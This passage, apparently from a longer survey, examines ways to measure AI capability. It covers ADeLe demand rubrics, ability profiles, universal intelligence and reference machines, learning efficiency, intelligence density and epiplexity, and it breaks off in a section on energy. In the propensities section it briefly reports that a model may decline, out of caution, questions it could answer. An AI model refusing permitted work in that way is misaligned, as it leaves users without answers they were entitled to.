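The most developed attempt is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A revised version appeared under the same title in *Nature* in 2026. José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both this work and the dispositional account, so the two are not independent.

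ADeLe grades every question on 18 demands:

| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
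| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere; volume, based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs |

The extraneous demands make a question harder without requiring more skill. Ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they take no more mathematical ability, so they rate higher on volume but not on quantitative reasoning. Human working time, which is METR's whole measure of difficulty, is therefore one of 18 demands here. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

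Each demand has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and gives three example questions for each. In the Sally–Anne test, for example, the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. This might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The levels are meant to be comparable across rubrics because they are defined by how few people can solve a question. A question's level is the smallest number l for which a random group of 10^l people would contain a solver at least 95% of the time. (The preprint has "highest" instead of "smallest", but a larger group is always more likely to contain a solver.) If one person in 100 can solve a question, a group of 100 contains a solver only 63% of the time, while a group of 1,000 almost always does, so the question is at level 3.

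Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one rubric and one question at a time and asked it to reason step by step before choosing a level. This produced 289,944 grades. The grades did not depend on which models failed, but model performance partly determined which questions were included, because the researchers left out benchmarks on which models like GPT-4 scored 75% or more.

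The grades show what a benchmark requires in practice. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time contain only a narrow range of difficulty, so they cannot show the difficulty at which a model starts to fail.

### Do people agree with the grades?

Five of the study's authors graded 50 questions for each rubric, with three of them grading each question. Their agreement index compares the spread of the grades with the spread expected from random grading. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually accept 0.7 as good. Agreement among the three graders, before any discussion, averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.70 for social sciences to 0.91 for natural sciences and two other demands. The graders then discussed their larger disagreements and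 settled on a single grade for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with those final grades averaged 0.86 and was never below 0.75.

This is good evidence that people and a language model can apply the rubrics similarly. It is weaker evidence that outsiders would, since the raters belonged to the team that developed the method. Agreement also doesn't show that the grades are right, because some raters lacked the expertise to judge the hardest questions, and everyone could share a mistaken idea of what makes a question difficult.

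### Reading an ability from a curve

Once the questions have grades, we can measure a model's ability on each demand by plotting its success rate against the level of that demand. But a question at level 2 for natural science might be at level 5 for logic, so a model that fails it may still know plenty of science. For each level of natural science, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level. This leaves about 3,800 of the 16,108 questions.

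A model's ability on a demand is the area under a falling logistic curve fitted to its success rates at each level. If the curve starts near 100%, this area is almost the same as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it had about an even chance of correctly answering questions just above level 4. Repeating this for all 18 demands gives the model's ability profile.

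An ability is less sensitive than a score to the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5 would lower Llama's score to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability. The calculation of a model's ability also uses only that model's results, so new models cannot change it, whereas they can on Epoch AI's index.

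However, the profiles still depend partly on the tasks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that selecting questions this way makes the results depend on which demands tend to occur together in the collection. Questions that need a lot of abstraction usually also need a lot of logic, so a model that fails them may lack either one. Voudouris and colleagues recommend varying one demand while holding the others constant, but Zhou and colleagues graded existing questions instead. Their curves show that success falls as a demand rises, but do not prove that this demand caused the failures.

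The profiles of 15 models nevertheless look sensible. Knowledge abilities depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length did better on logic, quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information. They also did better at modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this. A less repetitive set of 6,179 questions gave almost the same profiles.

Some abilities came out above 5, the highest level in the rubrics. These values depend on the assumption that success falls to zero at level 20, which the researchers add to every curve as an imaginary point with half of the total weight. If a model answered every question correctly, any steep curve that dropped between levels 5 and 20 would fit perfectly, so its ability could be 6 or 19. The scale has no upper limit, but the test can still run out of hard questions, and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15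 models, already answered 84% of them correctly.

### Predicting success on new tasks

Predicting whether a model will succeed on unfamiliar questions is a stronger test of the demand levels than the look of its profile. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict success from only the 19 numbers for each question. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a small Llama model trained on the full text.

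The table gives the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages give more weight to models that answered more questions correctly.

| Test questions | Demand levels | Word summary | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
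| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Predictions from the demand levels were no better than the trained Llama model's on familiar tasks, but they were better on new ones. On new benchmarks, the probabilities predicted from demand levels differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 and 12 points for the other two predictors. Training the demand-level predictor took four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the Llama predictor took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model.

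The advantage was smallest for o1, the strongest model. On new benchmarks, predictions based on the demand levels scored 0.83 for GPT-4o, against 0.74 for the trained Llama predictor, but the two were nearly equal for o1, at 0.71 and 0.70. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge o1. If they are right, the advantage should return with harder questions, which anyone could test with a newer model and a harder collection.

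To test whether the predictions need 18 separate demands, Zhou and colleagues tried simpler alternatives. When GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, that single rating scored about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. Six of the 19 numbers, chosen for their usefulness, scored 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost as well as all 19. Atypicality, volume and guessability alone scored 0.64 there, so part of what makes success predictable has nothing to do with skill. The detailed grades improve the predictions, but this doesn't establish that models have 18 distinct abilities.

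### How abilities combine within a task

A question usually makes several demands at once, so predicting success from an ability profile requires a rule for combining them. For example, GPT-4o graded the demands of one medical question in the collection as 5 for applied science (which includes medicine), 4 for natural science, 3 each for comprehension, logic and atypicality, and between 0 and 2 for everything else.

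Suppose a model has an ability of 6 on every demand except applied science, where it has 3. Zhou and colleagues describe a simple way to turn each comparison into a chance of success:

sᵢ = σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the model's ability on demand i, dᵢ is the question's level, and σ is the logistic curve. For applied science, σ(3 − 5) gives 12%. For natural science, σ(6 − 4) gives 88%, and the chance is at least 95% on each of the other 16 demands. They then combine the chances with a generalised average:

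S = [(s₁ʳ + s₂ʳ + … + s₁₈ʳ) / 18]^(1/r)

The number r controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting r to 1 gives the ordinary average, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and a very large negative value makes the weakest ability decide. The full formula has a nineteenth term for guessing, which the following predictions for the medical question leave out:

| Rule | Predicted success |
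|---|---|
| Ordinary average (r = 1) | 93% |
| Average with r = 0.25 | 89% |
| Geometric mean (r near 0) | 87% |
| Weakest ability decides | 12% |
| Every demand must be met, with independent chances | 8% |

The same profiles can therefore imply near-certain success or near-certain failure. In a smaller example, the preprint predicts that a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. This prediction assumes that one shortfall is enough to cause failure, but with r = 0.25, the formula without guessing would give the model a 57% chance of success.

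Zhou and colleagues tested three values of r. The best, 0.25, ranked successes above failures with a score of 0.76, only slightly better than the 0.74 for both the ordinary average and the geometric mean. A ranking test can't distinguish the geometric mean from the rule that every demand must be met independently. The geometric mean is the eighteenth root of that rule's prediction, so both put questions in the same order, even though the geometric mean predicts 87% for the medical question and the rule predicts 8%.

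The random forest learns from past results how demands affect success, so no one has to choose a formula. It predicted better than any of the averages, but its many decision trees do not give a simple rule that could be checked against a theory of the task.

Whether a strength can offset a weakness probably depends on the task. We can recognise a friend by face or voice, so good hearing can make up for poor sight. But someone who knows no Greek can't translate a Greek poem into English, however good their English is. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state their assumptions about this, because treating a score as evidence of capability depends on a theory of what capability is.

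Two rules from educational testing relate a solver's skills to success on a question. Under the first, the solver needs every skill the question involves. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Under the second, any one of the skills is enough because there are different ways to solve the question. Both rules allow for slips by solvers who have the necessary skills and lucky guesses by those who don't. If a model has an independent 80% chance of applying each of two skills correctly, its chance of success is 64% under the first rule and 96% under the second.

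Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks and analysed the results in four ways to show that the choice of theory matters in practice. In one analysis, they assumed that a movie recommendation task tested social reasoning, so models that did badly on it received low marks for that skill. In another, they added world knowledge as a possible cause of the same failures, and the models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly even though their answers were identical. A company choosing a model for its social skills could choose differently depending on which analysis it read.

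Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish a card explaining what a higher score is supposed to mean, how the tasks relate to skills, which conditions they varied or kept fixed, and whether another plausible theory would change the conclusions. The last item is the most useful for ability profiles. If a prediction is the same whether performance depends on the average of a model's abilities or on its weakest one, a user can rely on it without knowing which rule is right.

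### Are the levels a ratio scale?

Zhou and colleagues say they deliberately designed the demand levels as ratio scales, like length or temperature in kelvins. They would like to say that a question at level 6 makes twice the demand of one at level 3. The preprint gives four grounds for this:

- Level 0 is an absolute zero, at which the task makes no demand.
- The levels follow a consistent rule about how rare human solvers are.
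- Doubling the level halves the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers).
- Researchers often treat ordered categories as interval or ratio scales when there are at least five of them.

The claim that the log-odds of success halve whenever the demand level doubles conflicts with the logistic curves. On those curves, the log-odds equal the slope times the difference between ability and demand. For a model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, they are 2 at level 2, zero at level 4 and −4 at level 8. If the log-odds halved with each doubling, they would never reach zero. A model that succeeded more often than not on easy questions would then do so on questions of any difficulty, and its ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time, would be undefined.

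The rule about human solvers offers better support. If solvers really became ten times rarer with each level, equal steps would have a definite meaning, but the ratios between levels would still depend on how we count. Level 6 requires a group of 1,000,000 people and level 3 a group of 1,000, and the logarithms of those sizes, 6 and 3, have a ratio of 2. The preprint also gives a rule of thumb that one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question at level l. By that rule, one person in 100,000 can solve a level 6 question and one in 100 can solve a level 3 question, and the logarithms, 5 and 2, have a ratio of 2.5. Since the ratio changes with the position of zero, this would be an interval scale.

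Even an interval scale would need evidence that the tenfold steps are real. The researchers derived the rule from education statistics, with levels 1 to 5 of the knowledge rubrics corresponding roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. They extended it to the other rubrics as a rule of thumb. GPT-4o chooses a level by comparing a question with written descriptions, not by counting how many people can solve it. Zhou and colleagues write in the preprint that the rubrics show only cases on an ordinal scale. In the supplement they still call the scales ratio scales, but acknowledge a dispute in psychometrics over whether any order-preserving change to an ability scale would give an equally valid model.

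Accurate predictions don't establish how far apart the levels are either. A decision tree splits questions only by whether a level is above or below some cut-off. If we relabelled levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the random forest could divide the questions the same way and make the same predictions. Logistic regression does use the spacing, and it scored 0.80 on familiar tasks against the forest's 0.84, though it also cannot capture interactions between demands.

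For now, the evidence supports an ordinal scale for each demand. Such a scale can show that a model's success falls as questions need more logic, or that one model succeeds at higher levels than another. The study also concludes that the step from the second-largest to the largest model in a family brought diminishing gains in ability, but an ordinal scale can't support this because it depends on how the levels are spaced.

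### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

The rubrics take their categories from psychology, animal research and AI, but define their levels in terms of people. Models have failed at arithmetic that most people find easy, so levels based on how few people can solve a question could rank questions correctly for people but wrongly for models.

This objection can be tested, and most of the rubrics passed. For each demand, Zhou and colleagues took the questions on which no other demand was rated higher, and compared the demand's level with the models' success. Success tended to fall as the level rose for 17 of the 18 demands. The exception was spatial reasoning, possibly because few of the benchmarks tested it. Levels written with people in mind are therefore informative about what is difficult for language models, but this might not hold for systems that learn from material less like what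 people learn from.

Defining the levels by reference to people also limits how high the scale can go. The researchers propose a second set of rubrics to divide the questions now labelled 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. By their definition, level 10 would refer to a random group of ten billion people, which is more than are alive. If no human can solve a problem, we can't use the rarity of human solvers to tell whether it is slightly or vastly beyond us. A scale for such problems would need measurable features of the task itself, like the number of steps and digits in an arithmetic problem.

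### When the annotator changes

GPT-4o both graded the questions and was one of the models tested. It might have rated some questions as hard because it could not solve them, in which case the grades would depend on model failures. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o failed more often on questions where its grade differed from the human one. They found no general pattern, with an average correlation of −0.06. Correlations for individual demands ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, but each was based on only 50 questions, so much of that variation could be chance.

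They also repeated the grading with two other language models:

| Annotator | Average agreement with people | Prediction on new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The method does not depend on GPT-4o alone, but the much smaller Llama model was less reliable, especially on formal science, where its agreement with people was 0.54.

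But the prediction test would miss a consistent shift in the grades. Suppose a new annotator rated every question one level higher than the old one did. A predictor trained on the new grades would work just as well, but every model's measured ability would rise by about one level even though the models hadn't changed. When physicists replace a thermometer, they check for this kind of shift by measuring the same objects with both instruments. Anyone who updates the annotator could similarly regrade a fixed set of questions and adjust for the difference. Otherwise, profiles from 2026 and 2028 might not be comparable.

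### From abilities to tendencies

The newest models in the original study date from around the beginning of 2025, so its profiles are of little use for judging today's strongest systems. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to propensities, which are tendencies such as avoiding risk or answering questions beyond one's knowledge. It used GPT-4.1 as the annotator and tested six families of language models, deliberately pushing them towards one extreme or the other.

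More ability never hurts in the standard models, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Someone offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500 should take the second option, which pays $15 on average. A reckless chooser gambles on the $500, and an overcautious one takes the $10. The annotator therefore gives each question a lower and an upper limit on a scale from −3 to +3, and the model is likely to succeed if its tendency lies between them. Before some adjustments, the chance of success is proportional to

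σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the model's tendency, l and u are the limits, and a sets how sharply success falls outside them. If the upper limit is infinite, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula turns into the ordinary curve for an ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that tendencies and abilities together predicted success better than either did alone. This matters for ability profiles because a model may decline, out of caution, to answer a question it could have answered. On a curve of success against demand, that failure looks like a lack of ability, and changing the model's instructions might raise its apparent ability.

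## Can intelligence be defined without choosing a set of tasks?

All the measures so far start from tasks or texts that somebody selected. A few theorists have tried to avoid this selection by defining intelligence over every task a computer could set, by how efficiently a system learns, or by how much it can do for its size.

### Every computable environment at once

The best-known attempt relies on Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a given computer print a piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them.

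Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a right guess wins the coins. Chess games, exams and jobs fit the same format. The agent's universal intelligence is

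Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. The sum covers every environment that a program can describe. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with K(μ) = 10 therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with K(μ) = 20.

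Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard choosing the simpler rule as part of being intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their use of a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

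The formula gives a value to anything that can receive signals and choose actions, including an animal or a person. The value depends only on behaviour, not on what the agent is made of, and it does not change when other agents are added to the comparison. The formula also ranks some simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low value because it can play only chess. A crude program that records which actions have worked well gets a higher value than Deep Blue or an agent that acts at random.

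The limit on total reward involves an implicit choice about how to weigh earlier and later rewards. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which an agent chooses 0 or 1 in each round and receives that number as its reward. One agent chooses at random. Another chooses 0 for 100 rounds, then 1 until round 5,000, and then at random. The random agent does better at first, the other does better later, and in the long run their average rewards per round are equal. Which agent ranks higher depends on how much later rewards count. In universal intelligence, each environment sets this weighting by how it spreads a limited total reward over time.

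### The reference machine

The computer in the definition of K is called the reference machine. Switching to another one changes any complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. A 100-bit translator hardly matters for a million-bit file. But universal intelligence gives the most weight to the shortest programs, so a change of a few bits can decide how agents rank.

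Legg and Veness (2011) observe in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a reference machine similar to Lisp, a programming language suited to handling lists, would favour environments that involve lists. A machine similar to Prolog, a language based on logic, would favour environments with logical rules. Suppose there were only two environments, a sorting game and a logic game. On the list machine, the shortest program is 2 bits long for the sorting game and 5 bits long for the logic game. On the logic machine, these lengths are reversed. Agent S's expected reward is 0.9 from sorting and 0.2 from logic, while agent T's is 0.3 from sorting and 0.8 from logic.

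| | List machine | Logic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the sorting game | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Weight of the logic game | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| Score of agent S | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Score of agent T | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Agent S scores more than twice as high as Agent T on the list machine but less than half as high on the logic machine, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this effect need not average out, even over infinitely many environments. Suppose an agent always begins with the same action, and an environment gives no reward forever after that action but the maximum reward forever after any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, the agent scores below 0.001, and any agent that begins with a different action scores above 0.999, whatever they do in other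 environments. The low-scoring agent can even be AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine. For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which its score is almost the highest possible.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. Adding only about 10 bits to each program is enough to reduce the weight of every ordinary environment to a thousandth. We could require short translators to and from some trusted machine, but then somebody has to choose that machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Özkural (2015) suggests in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* using the laws of physics as the reference machine. These laws are the same for everyone,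 but somebody would still have to explain why the environments that physics makes simple should count most.

Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would have little effect on the measured intelligence of highly intelligent agents. This is plausible if one agent is better at nearly everything, but less so for close rivals with different strengths. The ranking of such rivals on an ordinary benchmark also depends on its mix of questions.

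### Sampling the environments

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every piece of data. Legg and Veness estimated it by generating random programs in BF, a language with eight basic symbols, and having the agent interact with each one. A random generator produces short programs more often than long ones, so an ordinary average of the rewards gives more weight to simple environments without anyone having to calculate K.

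They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation in any round. They also ran each remaining program twice, the second time with the signs of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. With 100,000 rounds per program, five learning algorithms ranked in the expected order, with an approximation of AIXI first. The approximation learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials.

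Small changes to the BF machine had little effect on the results, but Legg and Veness tried only this kind of machine and acknowledged that it was a single data point. Nearly 40% of their random programs had ten symbols or fewer, and they found that the very shortest did nothing interesting. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls universal intelligence practically uncomputable and replaces it with a finite list of weighted tasks, which has the same form as a benchmark score.

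Once someone has chosen a reference machine, universal intelligence is an average reward. Ratios of rewards are meaningful, but an agent that earns twice the reward is not necessarily twice as intelligent. The ratios also depend on where zero is set, which is no reward in Legg and Hutter's formula and a random agent's performance in the BF test. The evidence therefore supports at most a ranking of agents on one machine. The formula adds up one agent's results in different environments but gives no rule for combining agents. Legg and Veness tested only simple learning algorithms, and nobody appears to have published a universal intelligence score for a current language model.

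### A language model as the reference machine

A related test has produced results for current models. In C-test ONE, which Hernández-Orallo (2026) introduced in *Artificiality's First Exam*, the test-taker sees the beginning of a sequence and has to continue it. One sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, the first letters of the chemical elements in order. A small language model replaces the abstract reference machine, and a hint in English replaces the program. The difficulty of a sequence in bits is

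difficulty = −log₂ P(hint) + log₂(tokens used)

P(hint) is the probability that the reference model assigns to the hint after reading the visible terms. Hernández-Orallo considers hints that make the reference model continue the sequence correctly and searches for the one with the lowest total. A hint with a probability of one in a million contributes about 20 bits. If the model then uses 1,024 tokens to work out the answer, that adds 10 bits, for a total of 30. The second term, which counts tokens, follows Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which includes running time and is computable.

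Hernández-Orallo also excludes ambiguous sequences. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c if each letter appears once more than the one before, or with d if every letter after a appears twice. Of 151 generated sequences, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B as the reference model. Twelve language models attempted them, and success fell as difficulty rose (correlation −0.79). A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. These abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index for the ten models that appear in both.

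A sequence's difficulty therefore does not depend on which of the tested models fail it. The reference model can be much weaker than the models taking the test, because using a hint is easier than finding the pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated success rate fell to a third at a difficulty of 190 bits, while the hardest sequence had a difficulty of 380 bits.

However, the results do depend on the reference model. This table gives the difficulty, in bits, at which each tested model's estimated success rate fell to a third:

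| Tested model | Qwen3-8B as reference | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283 | 190 | 178 |
| GPT-5 nano | 219 | 131 | 131 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 160 | 94 | 125 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 153 | 105 | 97 |

Claude Haiku is ahead of Gemini Flash-Lite in the middle column and behind it in the other two. The reversal could be noise, because each of the three reference models approved a different set of 32 to 51 sequences. The two highest figures in the first column are also extrapolations, since Qwen3-8B approved no sequence harder than 190 bits.

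Hernández-Orallo describes the bits as a ratio scale, and code lengths are measured on one. But the ratio between two tested models changes with the reference model. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is 2.0 times Gemini Flash-Lite's with Qwen3-14B as the reference and 1.4 times with Phi-4, so changing the reference does more than change the unit. Each extra bit of difficulty also doubles the effort of a general search for the answer, so 200 bits is twice as many bits as 100 but requires 2¹⁰⁰ times as much searching. As with time horizons, we would have to decide which ratio represents capability. The test also has no rule for combining two models' abilities, and it covers only one kind of problem, sequences written in English.

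### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark, argues against measuring skill alone in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), because developers can make a system skilled at any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. If a person plays chess well, we can infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. A chess program may lack that ability, because its programmers may have worked out how to play and built that knowledge in.

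Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, the definition averages the following quantity over a scope of tasks:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty describes how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill in a new game. For both, the generalisation difficulty is 100 and the priors are 20, but one needed 30 units of experience and the other needed 180. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives efficiencies of 2 and 0.5.

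Someone still has to choose which tasks to include. Suppose the second system is better at learning languages, with an efficiency of 3 against the first system's 0.4. The first system is still more intelligent over games alone, but the second has the higher average over games and languages together. Chollet makes this choice openly. He designed ARC to test a human-like form of intelligence, assuming only prior knowledge close to what people have from birth.

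If we could measure all the terms in bits, the ratios between efficiencies would be meaningful. But the definition uses algorithmic information theory, so it has the same problems with reference machines and computability as universal intelligence. To apply it to a current language model, we would also have to count the relevant information in its training data, which companies mostly keep secret. Current models' ARC scores are not values of this formula. Hernández-Orallo notes that the test does not use the formula and that its designers mostly made the puzzles by hand and calibrated their difficulty on people.

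There is also no rule for combining the efficiencies of two systems. Even a perfect measure of learning efficiency would not measure capability, because a system can learn slowly and still end up able to do a great deal.

### Different outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares what a system can produce with the length of its description:

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

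N(S) is the number of independent outputs that system S can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other. C(S) is the length of the program and data needed to specify S, such as the total size of a neural network's weights. Choi calls the result intelligence density.

Choi uses multiplication to show how this separates memorising from knowing. A table of all products of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries of 14 bits each, or about 140,000 bits in total. Its density is log₂ 10,000, which is 13.3, divided by 140,000, or about 0.0001. The method taught in schools needs about 800 bits for a small multiplication table and the rules for carrying, so its density on the same problems is 0.017. The same 800 bits also work for longer numbers, so the density rises to 0.83 for 100-digit numbers and keeps growing, while a larger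 table would have an even lower density than the first. Choi says that a system knows a domain if its density grows without limit as the domain expands.

Choi claims that the measure is substrate-independent because the same computation gets the same value on any physical medium. But systems that behave alike can still get different values. The table and the school method give identical answers for numbers below 100, yet their densities differ by a factor of more than 100. Storing a neural network's weights with 16 bits each instead of 32 doubles its density, even if its answers stay the same. Choi accepts this and compares it to how physicists describe matter as quarks at one scale and atoms at another.

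Both N and C depend on a chosen domain of inputs and outputs, such as arithmetic, chess or language. Choi thinks this is right because intelligence is always relative to some domain. The formula also doesn't measure whether the outputs are right. A program that multiplied two numbers and then added 1 would have almost the same density as one that multiplied correctly. Legg and Hutter had already argued against judging intelligence relative to resources. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

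Density is a quotient of two lengths in bits, so it has a true zero and meaningful ratios once someone has chosen the domain and the level of description. Choi points out that log N adds across unrelated domains, so 20 bits in arithmetic and 30 in chess make 50. Density does not add. If two unrelated systems of equal size both have a density of 0.02, joining them doubles both log N and C, so the pair's density is still 0.02.

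Choi leaves the measurement of real systems to future work. The paper's main classification would not help compare them, because it classes chess engines, language models, human brains and the school method of multiplication all as systems that know their domain.

### Structure that a learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much a learner with limited computing power can get from a dataset. They divide the information in the data into a part the learner can't predict, like the digits of a random password, and structure it can discover and store in its model. They call the amount of this structure epiplexity. Formally, it is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a limit on computation.

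A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. Suppose a model reads four blocks of a million tokens each, and its average losses on them are 5, 4, 3.5 and 3 bits per token. The excess over the final loss is 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 bits per token, so the estimate is 3.5 million bits. The area would be zero for random digits, because the loss would never fall, and small for endless repetitions of one sentence, because the loss would fall almost at once.

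Epiplexity depends on the observer. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but its output looks random to any observer who has realistic computing power and doesn't know the secret starting value. An observer with unlimited computing power could discover the program.

Epiplexity still measures the data rather than the model. Its formal definition uses the best possible model within the computing limit, and a trained network only estimates the result. Finzi and colleagues intend it to help people choose training data. If we used the area to rank models, a slow learner could rank above a fast one. A second model with losses of 4, 3, 3 and 3 on the same text would have an area of only 1 million bits, although it learned sooner and finished with the same loss.

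Amounts of structure in bits can be compared as ratios if the computing limit stays the same. The amounts do not simply add, because a second copy of a book contains almost no new structure, and the order in which a learner reads two texts can matter. Finzi and colleagues estimated the epiplexity of several kinds of data and found it was related to how well models did on unfamiliar tasks. They did not use it to rank current AI systems, and they warn that structure learned from data may be irrelevant to a given task.

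### Why some weighting is unavoidable

We can't avoid choosing weights by treating all possible tasks equally, as a group of results called the no-free-lunch theorems shows. Suppose an agent sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences of three digits. An agent that repeats the second digit is right on 000, 011, 100 and 111, and an agent that always predicts the opposite of the second digit is right on the other four. Any other method also gets four right on average, because each opening pair of digits is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. If all eight sequences count equally, even the most advanced AI system does no better on average than random guessing.

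The tie disappears if some sequences count more. If 000 and 111 have twice the weight of the others, the agent that repeats the last digit scores 60% and its opposite scores 40%. If 010 and 101 have the doubled weight instead, the scores are reversed.

Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, so we can't rank agents by that standard. If two agents behave differently at some point, some environment leads them to that point and then rewards one of them forever and the other never. One agent can be better than another throughout a more limited set of environments, but somebody has to choose that set.

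The weights given to tasks need not be arbitrary. The world has regularities, so a system that expects patterns to continue has an advantage over one that expects the opposite. Legg and Veness suggest that an ideal reference machine would resemble the real world, so that each task would be as likely in the test as in reality. The weights would then be estimates that people could check against evidence. They would still depend on what the measurement is for, because a hospital and a software company face different tasks.

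## Can capability be expressed in energy, compute or money?

Joules, arithmetic operations and dollars are appealing units for capability because each already has a ratio scale, with a true zero and amounts that we can add or compare as ratios. However, energy and compute are what a system uses, and money is what people pay for it, so each proposal needs a rule that connects its unit to what the system can do.

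### Energy

Physics sets a minimum energy use for some kinds of computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is the Boltzmann constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whether the bit is in a chip or a brain.

In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier starts from this principle and studies the ratio

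power ÷ (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

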